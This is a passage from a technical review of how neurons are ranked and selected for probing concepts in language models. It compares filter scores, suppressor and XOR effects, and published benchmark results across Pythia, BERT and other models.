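| Model | Neurons in layer | Top 500 | Random 500 | Whole layer | Knowing only the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 14,336 | 0.8084 | 0.8069 | 0.769 | 0.72 |
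| Meditron | 11,008 | 0.7960 | 0.7890 | 0.782 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA | 11,008 | 0.7671 | 0.7633 | 0.739 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 14,336 | 0.8626 | 0.8584 | 0.815 | 0.67 |

The selected neurons clearly outperformed random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50, and the difference disappeared at around 300. Both kinds of set beat the whole layer, probably because a probe with over 10,000 inputs and about 17,000 training examples overfits. The direction along which the activations vary most gave AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.79 on its own, which is consistent with one signal spread over many neurons. Changing the selected neurons did not reliably reduce hallucination and worked no better than changing random ones.

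The last column of the table suggests another reason for the near-tie. BioMistral hallucinated on 61% of the questions in one exam dataset but on only 4.5% in a dataset of artificial questions about research papers, and the study pooled all four datasets. Based on the published counts, a predictor that scored each question only by its dataset's hallucination rate would reach an AUROC of 0.72 for BioMistral and 0.77 for Meditron. Almost any few hundred neurons can probably distinguish exam questions from questions about papers. Within each of the two exam datasets, probes at the same position reached only 0.55 to 0.58 for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA. For those two models, the comparison provides little evidence about whether the hallucination signal itself is redundant.

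Llama 3.1 gives the best evidence of the four. Probes within the two exam datasets reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the activations contain a signal about individual questions. On the pooled data, 500 random neurons came within 0.005 of the 500 best.

*NeuroActiSep* compares top-ranked neurons with 50 random draws from all layers, and the selected neurons did slightly worse. The comparison used the same general factual questions as the selection, and each set had as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions (a few thousand). The random sets had the higher average AUROC in all three models: 0.829 against 0.825 in Mistral 7B, 0.753 against 0.738 in Qwen2.5 7B, and 0.768 against 0.753 in Llama 3 8B. The gap in Mistral is smaller than the variation between folds, but the one in Llama is several times larger. Most of the top-ranked neurons came from the upper layers, and the paper suggests that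 many of these carry overlapping information. A random draw covers all depths, so its variety may make up for having weaker individual neurons.

The same number of neurons from the bottom of the ranking gave AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.52, about what guessing would give. Some neurons carry almost no signal, but random sets still do well because they include enough informative ones.

Similar results hold for grammar. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) used probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The probes worked well on about 10 neurons selected by an L1 penalty, or 0.01% of the total. Probes on random sets of the same size, averaged over 30 draws, also worked to some extent. The advantage of the selected neurons grew as the sets got smaller, as it does in the table for one shared signal.

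Older comparisons could give a different impression because of how they tested random sets. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, ranked the same kind of BERT units as Dalvi and colleagues by their weights in a trained classifier, then set all but 20% of the units to zero. For parts of speech, accuracy was 90.2% with the top 20% and 28.5% with a random 20%. For a harder grammatical tagging task, the figures were 75.1% and 71.1%, a small gap that the researchers attribute to redundancy. But they did not retrain the classifier after removing units, so its weights were still fitted to the full set. A fair test of redundancy needs retraining, which lets a random set make up for the missing units.

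### When near-copies are worth keeping

Redundancy is a less serious problem for individual scores than the two-neuron example suggests. Combining correlated neurons still reduces noise unless they are perfectly correlated. Eight neurons with d = 1 and ρ = 0.5 give D = 1.33 and an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.76 for one. A probe with k = 128 can therefore tolerate considerable overlap, and discarding every correlated neuron would reduce its accuracy. Redundancy does the most damage when k is very small, because each near-copy then takes up a large share of the k places.

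Someone listing the neurons involved with a concept wants the near-copies too, but an L1 penalty drops many of them more or less arbitrarily. When Cavus and colleagues refitted their L1 probe on resampled data, the average overlap between two selections (the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either) was between 0.45 and 0.69. When they switched to an L2 penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained top-ranked. Scoring neurons one at a time avoids this particular instability because a neuron's score doesn't depend on which of its near-copies are present.

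Individual scores still depend on what the researcher measures. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked the neurons of the same layer twice, once by gate value and once by the size of each neuron's full contribution to the residual stream. The two top-50 lists shared one to four neurons, depending on the model, but probes built from the two measurements had AUROCs within about 0.01 of each other. When a signal is this widespread, a short list is only a sample of the neurons that carry it.

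Neurons that look interchangeable can also substitute for one another inside the model. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines six MLP neurons linked to the pattern of "an" followed by a vowel. On 100 prompts, the researchers switched off the other neurons in the six layers concerned, apart from some that are always active, and tried all 64 combinations of the six. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from normal. Four of the five pairs that included a particular layer-14 neuron kept the divergence below 0.5. Pairing it with one neuron from layer 5 gave a divergence of only 0.07, so the model behaved almost as it did with all six. When the layer-14 neuron was off, fewer than five of the other neurons were enough to make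 up for its loss.

Someone who kept only the best neuron of the six would have missed the ones that can replace it, and switching off that neuron alone might have had little effect. A researcher can use a ranked list both to find such replacements and to build a predictor by grouping the neurons by their correlation within classes and reporting every member of each group. The predictor can then use one neuron per group, or the group's average, which is less noisy than a single neuron.

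## Neurons that are informative only in combination

Ranking neurons one at a time overrates near-copies, which score highly but add little to a probe. It also underrates some neurons, because a neuron with a score of zero can add a great deal when a probe, or the rest of the model, reads it together with another neuron.

### Exclusive-or

Subject-verb agreement errors in English are an example. "The dog barks" and "the dogs bark" are correct, while "the dog bark" and "the dogs barks" are errors. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 when the subject is plural and 0 otherwise, another does the same for the verb, and the dataset has equal numbers of each of the four kinds of sentence.

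| Sentence | Subject neuron | Verb neuron | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog barks | 0 | 0 | no |
| The dogs barks | 1 | 0 | yes |
| The dog bark | 0 | 1 | yes |
| The dogs bark | 1 | 1 | no |

The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two outputs, so a sentence is an error when exactly one of the neurons is active. The subject neuron and the verb neuron are each active on half of the errors and half of the correct sentences, so each has a mean difference of 0, an AUROC of 0.5 and 0 bits of mutual information with the label. Together they determine the label completely, so the pair carries 1 bit. Neuron D in the earlier comparison also had no mean difference, but its mutual information was high, whereas here no filter score can find either neuron.

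A linear probe cannot use the pair, for the same reason that it could not use neuron D. Both mean differences are zero, so logistic regression sets both weights to zero and gives every sentence a probability of one half. The best possible linear rule gets three of the four kinds of sentence right, for instance by calling every sentence an error unless both neurons are silent, but logistic regression does not choose that rule.

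A later layer of the language model could combine the subject and verb values, with one ReLU neuron computing max(0, subject − verb) and another computing max(0, verb − subject). Each would fire on half of the errors and on no correct sentence, so each would have a mean difference of 0.5, and ranking that layer's neurons would find both. Scanning all the layers therefore partly solves the XOR problem, but only if the model computes the combination somewhere.

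The zero scores also depend on how the researcher balanced the dataset. If the two neurons are independent over the whole dataset, the subject neuron has a mean difference of zero exactly when the verb neuron is active on half of the examples. With 30% plural subjects and 30% plural verbs, the subject neuron would be active on 50% of the errors and only 16% of the correct sentences, so its score would be well above zero. Researchers often balance the four kinds of sentence on purpose, so that a probe cannot succeed by detecting plurals alone, but this also gives both neurons a score of zero.

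Scoring pairs of neurons would find XOR, and this is feasible within one layer for units that are either on or off. But a label can also depend on whether an odd number of three neurons are active. Every pair is then uninformative too, and there are far more triples than pairs to score.

### Suppressor neurons

A linear probe can benefit from a neuron with a score of zero if that neuron shares noise with an informative one. Suppose neuron 1 responds to insults but also to informal writing in general, while neuron 2 responds only to informal writing. Informal writing is equally common in both classes, so neuron 2 has no relation to the label by itself. Suppose also that both neurons are scaled to a standard deviation of 1 within each class, that their mean differences are 1 and 0, and that their within-class correlation is 0.9.

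Now subtract $w$ times neuron 2 from neuron 1. The mean difference is still 1, because neuron 2 contributes nothing to it. The variance within each class becomes

$$1 + w^2 - 2(0.9)w$$

which is smallest at $w = 0.9$, where it is 0.19. The standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.436, so the separation D rises from 1 to 1/0.436 = 2.29. If the activations are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the class means is right with probability $\Phi(D/2)$, so balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) rises from 69% to 87%. Neuron 2 is a suppressor, since it cancels the part of neuron 1 that has nothing to do with insults.

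For a general correlation ρ, $D^2 = d_1^2/(1-\rho^2)$. The table uses $d_1 = 1$, and its last column gives the Cohen's d that an independent neuron would need to help as much as the suppressor does.

| ρ | D | Balanced accuracy | Equivalent independent neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 69% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 70% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 72% | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 76% | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 87% | 2.06 |

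A single suppressor needs a strong correlation with neuron 1 to matter much, but many weakly correlated ones can have the same effect. If none of the neurons in a group has a mean difference, but together they predict a share $R^2$ of neuron 1's variance within the classes, then $D^2 = d_1^2/(1-R^2)$. A hundred neurons could reach an $R^2$ of 0.81 even if each is only weakly correlated with neuron 1.

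Suppressors are an extreme case of a rule that also covers near-copies. Adding a second neuron with a mean difference of $d_2$ raises $D^2$ by

$$\frac{(d_2 - \rho d_1)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose one neuron has $d_1 = 1$ and its within-class correlation with a second neuron is ρ = 0.9. The second neuron adds 0.05 to the squared Mahalanobis distance between the classes if $d_2 = 1$, nothing if $d_2 = 0.9$, and 4.26 if $d_2 = 0$. A ranking by Cohen's d puts the two that add little or nothing well above the suppressor, which is the neuron with $d_2 = 0$.

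### Weights against patterns

A probe trained on both neurons gives neuron 2 a large weight, but its mean difference is zero. The same disagreement arose in brain imaging when researchers began to train classifiers on many measurement channels at once and to read the weights as a map of where the brain represents something. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives, as its simplest example, one channel that records a signal plus the heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the classifier's weights are 1 and −1, equal in size even though the second channel contains none of the signal.

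The second example has two channels whose noise is correlated at about −0.77. The channel with class information correlates with the label at 0.83, and the other channel at 0.04. The best linear classifier's output correlates with the label at 0.92, and the classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

Haufe and colleagues separate two kinds of quantity. A classifier's weights form a filter that extracts the signal from the data (a different use of the word from "filter score"). An activation pattern describes how strongly each channel reflects the signal, and for a linear classifier with output $s$ it is

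$$a_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_j, s)}{\text{Var}(s)}$$

For the two neurons above, with balanced classes and $s = x_1 - 0.9x_2$, the covariance with $s$ is 1.25 − 0.81 = 0.44 for neuron 1 and 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 for neuron 2. (Neuron 1's variance is 1.25 because the covariance is computed over both classes together.) Neuron 2's entry in the pattern is therefore 0. For the best linear classifier on two normal classes with equal covariance, the pattern is proportional to the vector of mean differences. Ranking neurons by mean difference therefore amounts to ranking them by pattern, while ranking them by a trained probe's coefficients amounts to ranking them by filter weight.

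Whether the suppressor belongs on a list of neurons for insults depends on the purpose of the list. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon, who needs to know which tissue supports a function, with the designer of a brain-computer interface, who only needs to decode what the patient intends. A surgeon who relied on classifier weights might cut the wrong area and miss the right one. By the surgeon's standard, the suppressor does not belong on the list, because its most activating texts are all informal writing and its activation alone gives no evidence of an insult. Non-zero weights on both the suppressor and the neuron it is paired with show only that at least one of them carries the signal.

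Neuron 2's usefulness also depends on the correlation staying high. If the probe is trained on the data above and then applied to text in which the correlation is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the separation falls from 2.29 to 1.05, barely better than neuron 1 alone. If the correlation disappears, the separation falls to 0.74, and the probe would do better without neuron 2.

But removing an electrode changes nothing in the brain, whereas a neuron is part of the model's computation. Later layers apply weights to its activation, much as a classifier does, and a later neuron could compute the same difference as the probe. Switching off neuron 2 would then reduce the separation that reaches that later neuron from 2.29 to 1, although neuron 2 never responds to insults. A list of everything the model needs to detect insults should therefore include it. The probe's weights don't show whether the model uses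 neuron 2 in this way, since the probe would find the correlation either way. A sensible list gives the mean difference and the probe weight in separate columns, so that a reader can recognise a suppressor by its near-zero difference and large weight.

### A phrase shared among polysemantic neurons

A neuron can also score high and still be a poor detector by itself. This happens when a layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Each neuron then has to respond to several unrelated features, and only a combination of neurons identifies any one of them.

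Gurnee and colleagues looked for this with 21 two-word terms whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each term, the positive class had 2,000 short passages ending with it. The negative class had 4,000 passages ending with the first word followed by something else, and 4,000 ending with the second word preceded by something else. Many single neurons separated the classes almost perfectly, but on a much wider body of text they also activated on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

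In Pythia 1B, three neurons from one layer activate on "social security" and are mostly inactive on phrases that contain only one of the two words. Each also activates on other phrases, sometimes more strongly than on "social security". The sum of the three activations separated "social security" nearly perfectly from every other token combination in the data.

The sum works because each neuron responds to a different set of unrelated phrases. Suppose "social security" makes up one in 100,000 word pairs, and each neuron activates on it and on a random 2% of all other pairs. The chance that the phrase is "social security" is 0.05% if one neuron is active, 2.4% if two are, 56% if three are, and 98% if four are. It also helps that a text can end in only one phrase at a time, so two phrases that share a neuron never activate it together. Neurons that respond to many phrases are therefore an efficient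 way to represent phrases, but might work less well for concepts that often occur together.

Filter scores do detect such neurons. In this illustration each one has an AUROC of 0.99, but a researcher who looks only at the score will mistake it for a "social security" neuron. A researcher who ranks neurons by precision on ordinary text may discard it, because its precision is only 0.05%.

A probe may improve greatly with more neurons for reasons other than superposition, and Gurnee and colleagues describe two. The concept may be a union of other concepts, as with "athlete", for which they found separate neurons for different sports. It may also be an intersection. They found neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive, and a concept such as "living female soccer player" might need both of those and a soccer neuron. Checking which neurons are active together can rule out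 a union, since usually only one sport neuron is active for each athlete, but it cannot distinguish an intersection from superposition, because all the neurons are active together in both cases.

### Comparing neurons with random directions

A concept might also need several neurons because the layer represents each concept along its own direction, and those directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes. There would then be no superposition, and no reason to look at neurons.

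In Pythia 1B, the neurons predicted better than random directions, which is evidence against this. In each of layers 1 to 4, Gurnee and colleagues fitted a one-variable probe on each of the 100 neurons with the largest mean difference and recorded the F1 of the best 50. They did the same for the random directions, averaging over five random matrices. If the layer's representation were simply rotated, the neurons should have had no advantage.

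Usually between one and five neurons had a notably higher F1 than the rest of the top 50, which were still good. When Gurnee and colleagues measured logistic loss instead, it fell steadily as they added neurons to the probe, up to a break point after which more neurons gave no gain. They suggest that the break point may indicate how many neurons the layer uses for a phrase. This is plausible but indirect, since the break point also depends on the probe and the data. Gurnee and colleagues think the test understates the advantage of neurons over random directions, because the negative examples were easy and random directions could exploit other differences in context.

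### Truth, and the features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Some concepts seem to have no small set of neurons that detects them well. Gurnee and colleagues probed the Pythia models for falsehood on CounterFact, a dataset of true and false completions of factual sentences. Probes on a few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept rising with the number of neurons, k, until about k = 1,024, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They think the probe detects something like confusion at an unexpected completion, not falsehood itself.

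To save compute, every experiment started with only the 1,024 neurons in each layer that had the largest mean difference. The gains may therefore have stopped at 1,024 because no candidates were left. This filter would also have removed any suppressor with a small mean difference before the probe could use it.

An idealised calculation shows how weak each neuron's filter score can be when the signal is spread across many neurons. An accuracy of 90% on balanced classes requires a D of 2.56. If 1,024 independent neurons contribute equally, each has a d of only 0.08, and a threshold on one of them is right 51.6% of the time. With 1,000 examples per class, the standard error of d is 0.045. The highest score among 4,096 neurons with no relation to the label would be about 0.17, twice the true d of the informative ones, so the top of the ranking would be largely due to chance.

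In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) examined how often single neurons match the features of a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained an SAE with about one million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. For a random sample of these latents, they computed the correlation between the latent's activations and those of every MLP neuron in all the preceding layers. The highest correlation was 0.3 or less for 82% of the sampled latents. The texts that activate a latent had almost no resemblance in meaning to those that activate its best-matching neuron.

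This rules out a dedicated neuron for most of the latents, but some neurons could still respond to the same thing as a latent along with other things. Suppose a latent fires on a small share $p$ of tokens, and a neuron fires at a fixed strength on all of those tokens and on others, a share $q$ in total. Their correlation is about $\sqrt{p/q}$. A neuron that fires on every token where the latent does, but eleven times as often overall, would have a correlation of only 0.3, so low correlations are what one would expect from polysemantic neurons. Some latents may also come from attention layers, which feed the residual stream but have no MLP neurons.

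The sample consisted of concepts the SAE had learned, many of them narrow. Researchers more often ask about broad concepts, such as the language of a text, which are more likely to have a dedicated neuron. In Pythia, Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that respond to nearly all French text. For narrower concepts, scoring SAE latents instead of neurons avoids part of the problem, because each latent is already a learned combination of neurons.

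### The chain rule and conditional scores

Mutual information gives an exact account of what a second neuron adds. The chain rule for two neurons is

$$I(x_1, x_2; Y) = I(x_1; Y) + I(x_2; Y \mid x_1)$$

The last term, $I(x_2;Y\mid x_1)$, is the conditional mutual information. It is the information neuron 2 gives about the label among examples where neuron 1 has a given activation, averaged over all the activations of neuron 1. Plain ranking uses $I(x_2;Y)$ instead. As in the analysis of mRMR, the conditional term equals $I(x_2;Y)$ plus the information the neurons share within the classes, minus the information they share overall.

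The table applies this to three possible partners for neuron 1, with balanced classes and all quantities in bits. In the first two rows, neuron 1 has d = 1 and a within-class correlation of 0.9 with its partner.

| Partner | Information by itself | Shared overall | Shared within classes | Information it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy, d = 1 | 0.16 | 1.35 | 1.20 | 0.01 |
| Suppressor, d = 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 1.20 | 0.42 |
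| Other half of an XOR pair | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The suppressor and the XOR partner carry no information individually. All the information they add comes from the term in the fourth column, the only term that can make a combination of neurons carry more information than the sum of what each carries alone.

The scores that Brown and colleagues traced to a single objective are mostly versions of one formula. For a candidate $x_j$ and the set $S$ of neurons already chosen, it is

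$$J(x_j) = I(x_j;Y) - \beta\sum_{s\in S} I(x_s;x_j) + \gamma\sum_{s\in S} I(x_s;x_j\mid Y)$$

Plain ranking sets both β and γ to zero. Minimum-redundancy selection sets β to $1/|S|$ and γ to zero, which gives the suppressor a score of −0.78, below a pure-noise neuron. Joint mutual information is equivalent to setting both to $1/|S|$, and it gives the suppressor 0.42 when neuron 1 is the only neuron chosen so far. Conditional infomax feature extraction sets both to 1, so the sums are not scaled down as the set grows.

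A conditional term finds suppressors more reliably than XOR pairs, because the search adds one neuron at a time. At the start, $S$ is empty and every version of the formula reduces to ranking neurons individually. Neuron 1 of the suppressor pair has d = 1, so it has a good chance of entering early, and the suppressor's score then rises sharply. Both neurons in an XOR pair start with a score of zero, so the search finds one only after it has chosen the other for some unrelated reason. The formula also scores neurons only in pairs, so it misses a label that depends on whether an odd number of three neurons is active, even when two of them are already in $S$.

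A good set of neurons can still be useless to a particular probe. Brown and colleagues split the loss of a classifier, on unlimited data, into three parts:

- how far the classifier's predictions are from the best possible predictions given the selected neurons
- the information about the label that remains in the unselected neurons
- the uncertainty about the label that would remain even with all the neurons

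Filters try to reduce the second part and leave the first to the classifier trained later. For the XOR pair, the second and third parts are zero, but a linear probe still has a loss of 1 bit per example, all from the first part. A researcher who uses conditional scores to find such pairs also needs a probe that can represent the combination, such as a small decision tree or a linear probe with the product of the two activations as an extra input.

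### Any ordering is possible

These examples might look like special constructions that a cleverer score could handle. Cover (1974), in *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best*, had already ruled out one hope, that the trouble comes only from correlation. Here is an illustration with three units that either fire or stay silent, balanced classes, and no dependence between units within a class:

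| Units | Fires on positives | Fires on negatives | Error of the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 10.0% |
| B | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |
| C | 71% | 1% | 15.0% |
| A and B | | | 8.3% |
| A and C | | | 6.9% |
| B and C | | | 5.9% |

Mean difference, correlation, AUROC and mutual information all rank the units in the order A, B, C, but B and C make the best pair. Each rarely fires on negatives, so a rule that answers "positive" when either fires catches 94% of the positives with a 6% false-alarm rate. Any such rule that includes A has a false-alarm rate of at least 10%. The earlier result that ranking by |d| is optimal for independent neurons does not apply here, because it also requires normal activations with equal variance in both classes.

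Cover and Van Campenhout (1977), in *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*, proved a more general result for normal distributions. All the possible sets of any number of neurons can be ranked by error in any order, as long as adding a neuron to a set never increases its error. For every such ranking, there are two normally distributed classes, with opposite means and the same covariance, for which the best classifiers on those sets have errors in that order.

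The order of the single neurons therefore doesn't determine which pair is best. For example, suppose neuron 1 has d = 1 and is independent of the others, neuron 2 has d = 0.6, and neuron 3 has d = 0 and a within-class correlation of 0.9 with neuron 2. The top two neurons, 1 and 2, give a balanced accuracy of 72%, while neurons 2 and 3 give 75%. No rule that uses only single-neuron scores can guarantee the best pair, however it computes them, because a different covariance can change which pair is best without changing any of the scores.

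The theorem also limits methods that look at more than one neuron at a time. In this example, forward selection would start with neuron 1, so it could never select neurons 2 and 3 alone. Ranking all the pairs does not determine the best triple either, so scores built from pairs have no general guarantee. Cover and Van Campenhout concluded that no known sequential method short of an exhaustive search is optimal, even for normal data. Exact methods that skip many subsets rely on the one condition the theorem leaves in place, that removing neurons from a set never lowers its error. If a set of 20 neurons has a higher error than the best set of 8 found so far, no subset of those 20 can beat that set of 8.

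The theorem shows what can happen, but not how often. It also covers only the order of the errors, not how much they differ. The best set of eight neurons in a layer may be one that no ranking would produce, yet its error may be only a fraction of a percentage point lower than that of the eight top-ranked neurons.

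## Measured comparisons with methods that choose neurons jointly

A ranking can miss the best set of neurons, but only experiments on real activations can show how large the loss usually is. Those experiments compare filter scores with methods that look at many neurons at once, and three such methods come up repeatedly:

- L1-regularised probing ranks the neurons by their weights in one L1-penalised logistic regression on all the candidates.
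- Greedy Gaussian selection describes the activations in each class by a multivariate normal distribution and adds neurons one at a time, always taking the one that most improves the resulting classifier.
- Exact sparse classification looks for the k neurons whose linear classifier has the lowest training loss, and can prove that no other set of k does better.

The Gaussian version of forward selection avoids the repeated refitting that makes other versions slow. It fits one multivariate normal to all the neurons, then gets the distribution of any subset by deleting the other neurons' entries from the mean and their rows and columns from the covariance matrix.

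### The Pythia comparison

The broadest comparison on MLP neurons comes from Gurnee and colleagues. It covers seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 yes-or-no concepts, including human languages, programming languages, parts of speech, two-word terms, LaTeX notation and facts about people. For each combination of model, concept and layer, each method chose between one and eight neurons. The researchers then fitted a new logistic regression on the chosen neurons and measured its F1 on held-out text. For each model and concept they kept the best layer's F1, and they averaged the results:

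| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.729 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.863 | 0.869 | 0.880 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
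| L1 probe weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.897 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact method | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.884 | 0.896 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

With one neuron, the mean difference does as well as the exact method, and L1 does worst of the real methods. An L1 weight reflects what a neuron adds to all the others in the fit, which is a poor guide to how well it works by itself. L1 is ahead of the mean difference from three neurons onwards, and its lead grows to 0.016 with eight neurons. L1 reaches 0.890 with five neurons, while the mean difference needs eight.

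Gurnee and colleagues describe the top methods as always within 1% of each other. The mean difference trails by slightly more than that at k = 8, but this gap is small compared with the gap between any of these methods and random neurons. The single neuron with the largest mean difference gives an F1 of 0.832, compared with 0.755 for eight random neurons. The researchers found largely the same results when they used the Matthews correlation coefficient instead of F1.

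The F-statistic row also covers Cohen's d, the t-statistic and correlation, since all of them give the same ranking on a two-class label. It nearly ties with the raw mean difference, which suggests that differences in scale between neurons did little harm here. Mutual information, estimated with Ross's nearest-neighbour method, scores slightly below the mean difference at every k and takes 110 times as long. One likely reason for the lower score is that the final probe is linear, so it can't use the non-linear relations that raise a neuron's mutual information.

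The random baseline takes 0.26 seconds without scoring any neurons, so most of the mean difference's 0.29 seconds probably goes to fitting the final probe, and only a few hundredths of a second to scoring. The seven models have 146 layers in total. One run for each layer and each of 100 concepts would take about 71 minutes with the mean difference, 32 hours with L1, 5 days with mutual information and 9 days with the exact method.

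### What the Pythia design leaves out

The methods compared here chose from neurons already shortlisted by mean difference, with the same limit of 1,024 per layer as in the search for a falsehood signal. The shortlist covers half of a layer in Pythia 70M but only one sixteenth in Pythia 6.9B. In the larger models, suppressors and members of XOR pairs had little chance of being shortlisted, so the experiment hardly tested the neurons for which joint selection should help most.

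The shortlist also favours the mean difference over the F-statistic. The F-statistic can give a high rank to a neuron with small activations that separate the classes cleanly, but the shortlist may already have excluded that neuron.

The exact method had even tighter limits: it chose from only 50 neurons and had to stop after 60 seconds, which it often reached at larger values of k. There are about 537 million ways to choose 8 neurons from 50, and about 54 billion times as many ways to choose 8 from 1,024. These limits are one reason L1, which doesn't guarantee the best set, could overtake the exact method. Another is that the exact method's guarantee applies only to a particular training loss with a particular L2 penalty, which the researchers often had to set fairly high to speed up the search. The set with the lowest penalised training loss may not have the highest F1 on new text.

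It is unclear how the gap would change without the shortlist. With a whole layer to choose from, L1 might find suppressors and widen its lead, but it might also overfit, since some concepts had only a few thousand examples and a layer of Pythia 6.9B has 16,384 neurons.

The researchers picked the best layer by its F1 on the held-out text, then reported that same F1. Picking the highest of up to 32 noisy values makes every method look somewhat better than it is, probably including the random neurons. The table also averages over all the concepts, so it doesn't show how much a method would help someone searching for one particular concept. An average gain of 0.016 could be a small improvement on every concept, or a gain of 0.16 on one concept in ten and nothing on the rest.

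### Separating the ranking from the classifier

The Pythia comparison used the same kind of probe to test every method's neurons. Earlier studies often trained a probe, ranked the neurons by it, and then judged the ranking by how well the same probe did on the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov object that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier, because a good or bad score may reflect the classifier rather than the chosen neurons.

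They tested this on the dimensions of multilingual BERT's word representations. The tasks were to predict grammatical attributes, such as number, gender, tense and case, in nine languages. Running them on layers 2, 7 and 12 gave 156 settings. They compared three rankings: by the weights of a linear probe, by greedy Gaussian selection, and by Probeless, their own method, which sums mean differences. They also tested each ranking in reverse, with the worst neurons first, and a random ranking. They used all seven rankings with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier.

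In almost half the settings, as expected, every ranking did better than random order, and random order did better than every reversed ranking. In some of the other settings, the Gaussian classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear classifier did with its own best neurons, and in the rest the linear classifier had the same advantage over the Gaussian one. A researcher who compared only complete methods, each ranking with its own classifier, would have credited the ranking for a difference that came from the classifier.

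Antverg and Belinkov trace both failures to the Gaussian classifier. It tends to memorise each word's label. They checked this with a control task that gives each word type a random label, so that only memorising can help. Once the probes used more than a certain number of neurons, the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task was larger for the linear classifier in every setting. Memorising helps especially with parts of speech, since words such as pronouns and determiners come from small fixed lists. In other settings, few or none of the informative dimensions were normally distributed, so the Gaussian classifier modelled them badly, and its accuracy sometimes fell below that of always guessing the most common label.

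Comparing rankings fairly requires using the same classifier for each. With small sets of neurons, the greedy Gaussian ranking did best, and even the linear classifier did better with it than with its own ranking. With larger sets, the linear probe's ranking did best. Ranking by mean difference gave "decent performance" but usually did worse than the other two.

With ten neurons, the mean-difference ranking was significantly better than the linear probe's ranking, whichever classifier used the neurons. With 50 or 150 neurons, it was significantly worse. The order also reversed on Pythia, where the mean difference beat L1 weights at k = 1 and 2 but lost from k = 3, although the two studies used different units and numbers of neurons. Probe weights seem to be good for choosing a larger set of neurons that has to work together, but poor for finding the few best ones.

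Probeless gives higher scores to dimensions that split a label's values into large groups. For an attribute with several values, such as case, part of the mean difference's deficit may therefore come from this formula and not from scoring neurons one at a time. The order of the three rankings changed when Antverg and Belinkov altered the selected dimensions inside the model instead of probing them, as the next section describes.

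### Ranking methods by vote

Because a classifier may favour some rankings over others, another way to compare methods is to check which neurons they agree on, without using a classifier. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) did this for BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, three text encoders with 12 layers of 768 dimensions each. It compared six methods: the mean difference, intersection over union (IoU), Gaussian selection, and linear probes with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or both (the elastic net). IoU sets a threshold for a neuron, then divides the number of tokens where the neuron is above the threshold and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these holds.

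They scored each method in two ways. Average overlap compares a method's top neurons with those of each other method, dividing the number of neurons they share by the number that appear in either set. NeuronVote merges all the methods' rankings, giving more weight to neurons near the top, and measures each method's overlap with the merged list. The table shows both scores for part-of-speech concepts in BERT, averaged over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in layers 1, 6 and 12. It also shows the accuracies of an unregularised linear probe on the top 30 and top 100 neurons, which Fan and colleagues published for four of the methods and averaged over all layers.

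| Method | Accuracy, 30 neurons | Accuracy, 100 neurons | Average overlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | | | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 probe | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| L2 probe | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Gaussian selection | | | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

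The mean difference came first in both votes. Across the three models and three layers, it had the highest NeuronVote in eight of nine cases. The exception was layer 1 of BERT, where the elastic net was slightly ahead. Fan and colleagues conclude that the mean difference is the most consistent method.

The accuracy results are evidence against reading this as a win for the mean difference. The L2 probe picked the neurons that predicted best at every size tested, yet it came fifth of six in NeuronVote. Fan and colleagues would reply, fairly, that a linear classifier favours neurons chosen by a linear classifier. But the vote is also biased, because it gives a low score to any method that finds useful neurons the others miss. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that methods with near-identical rankings could form a "lobby" and skew the result.

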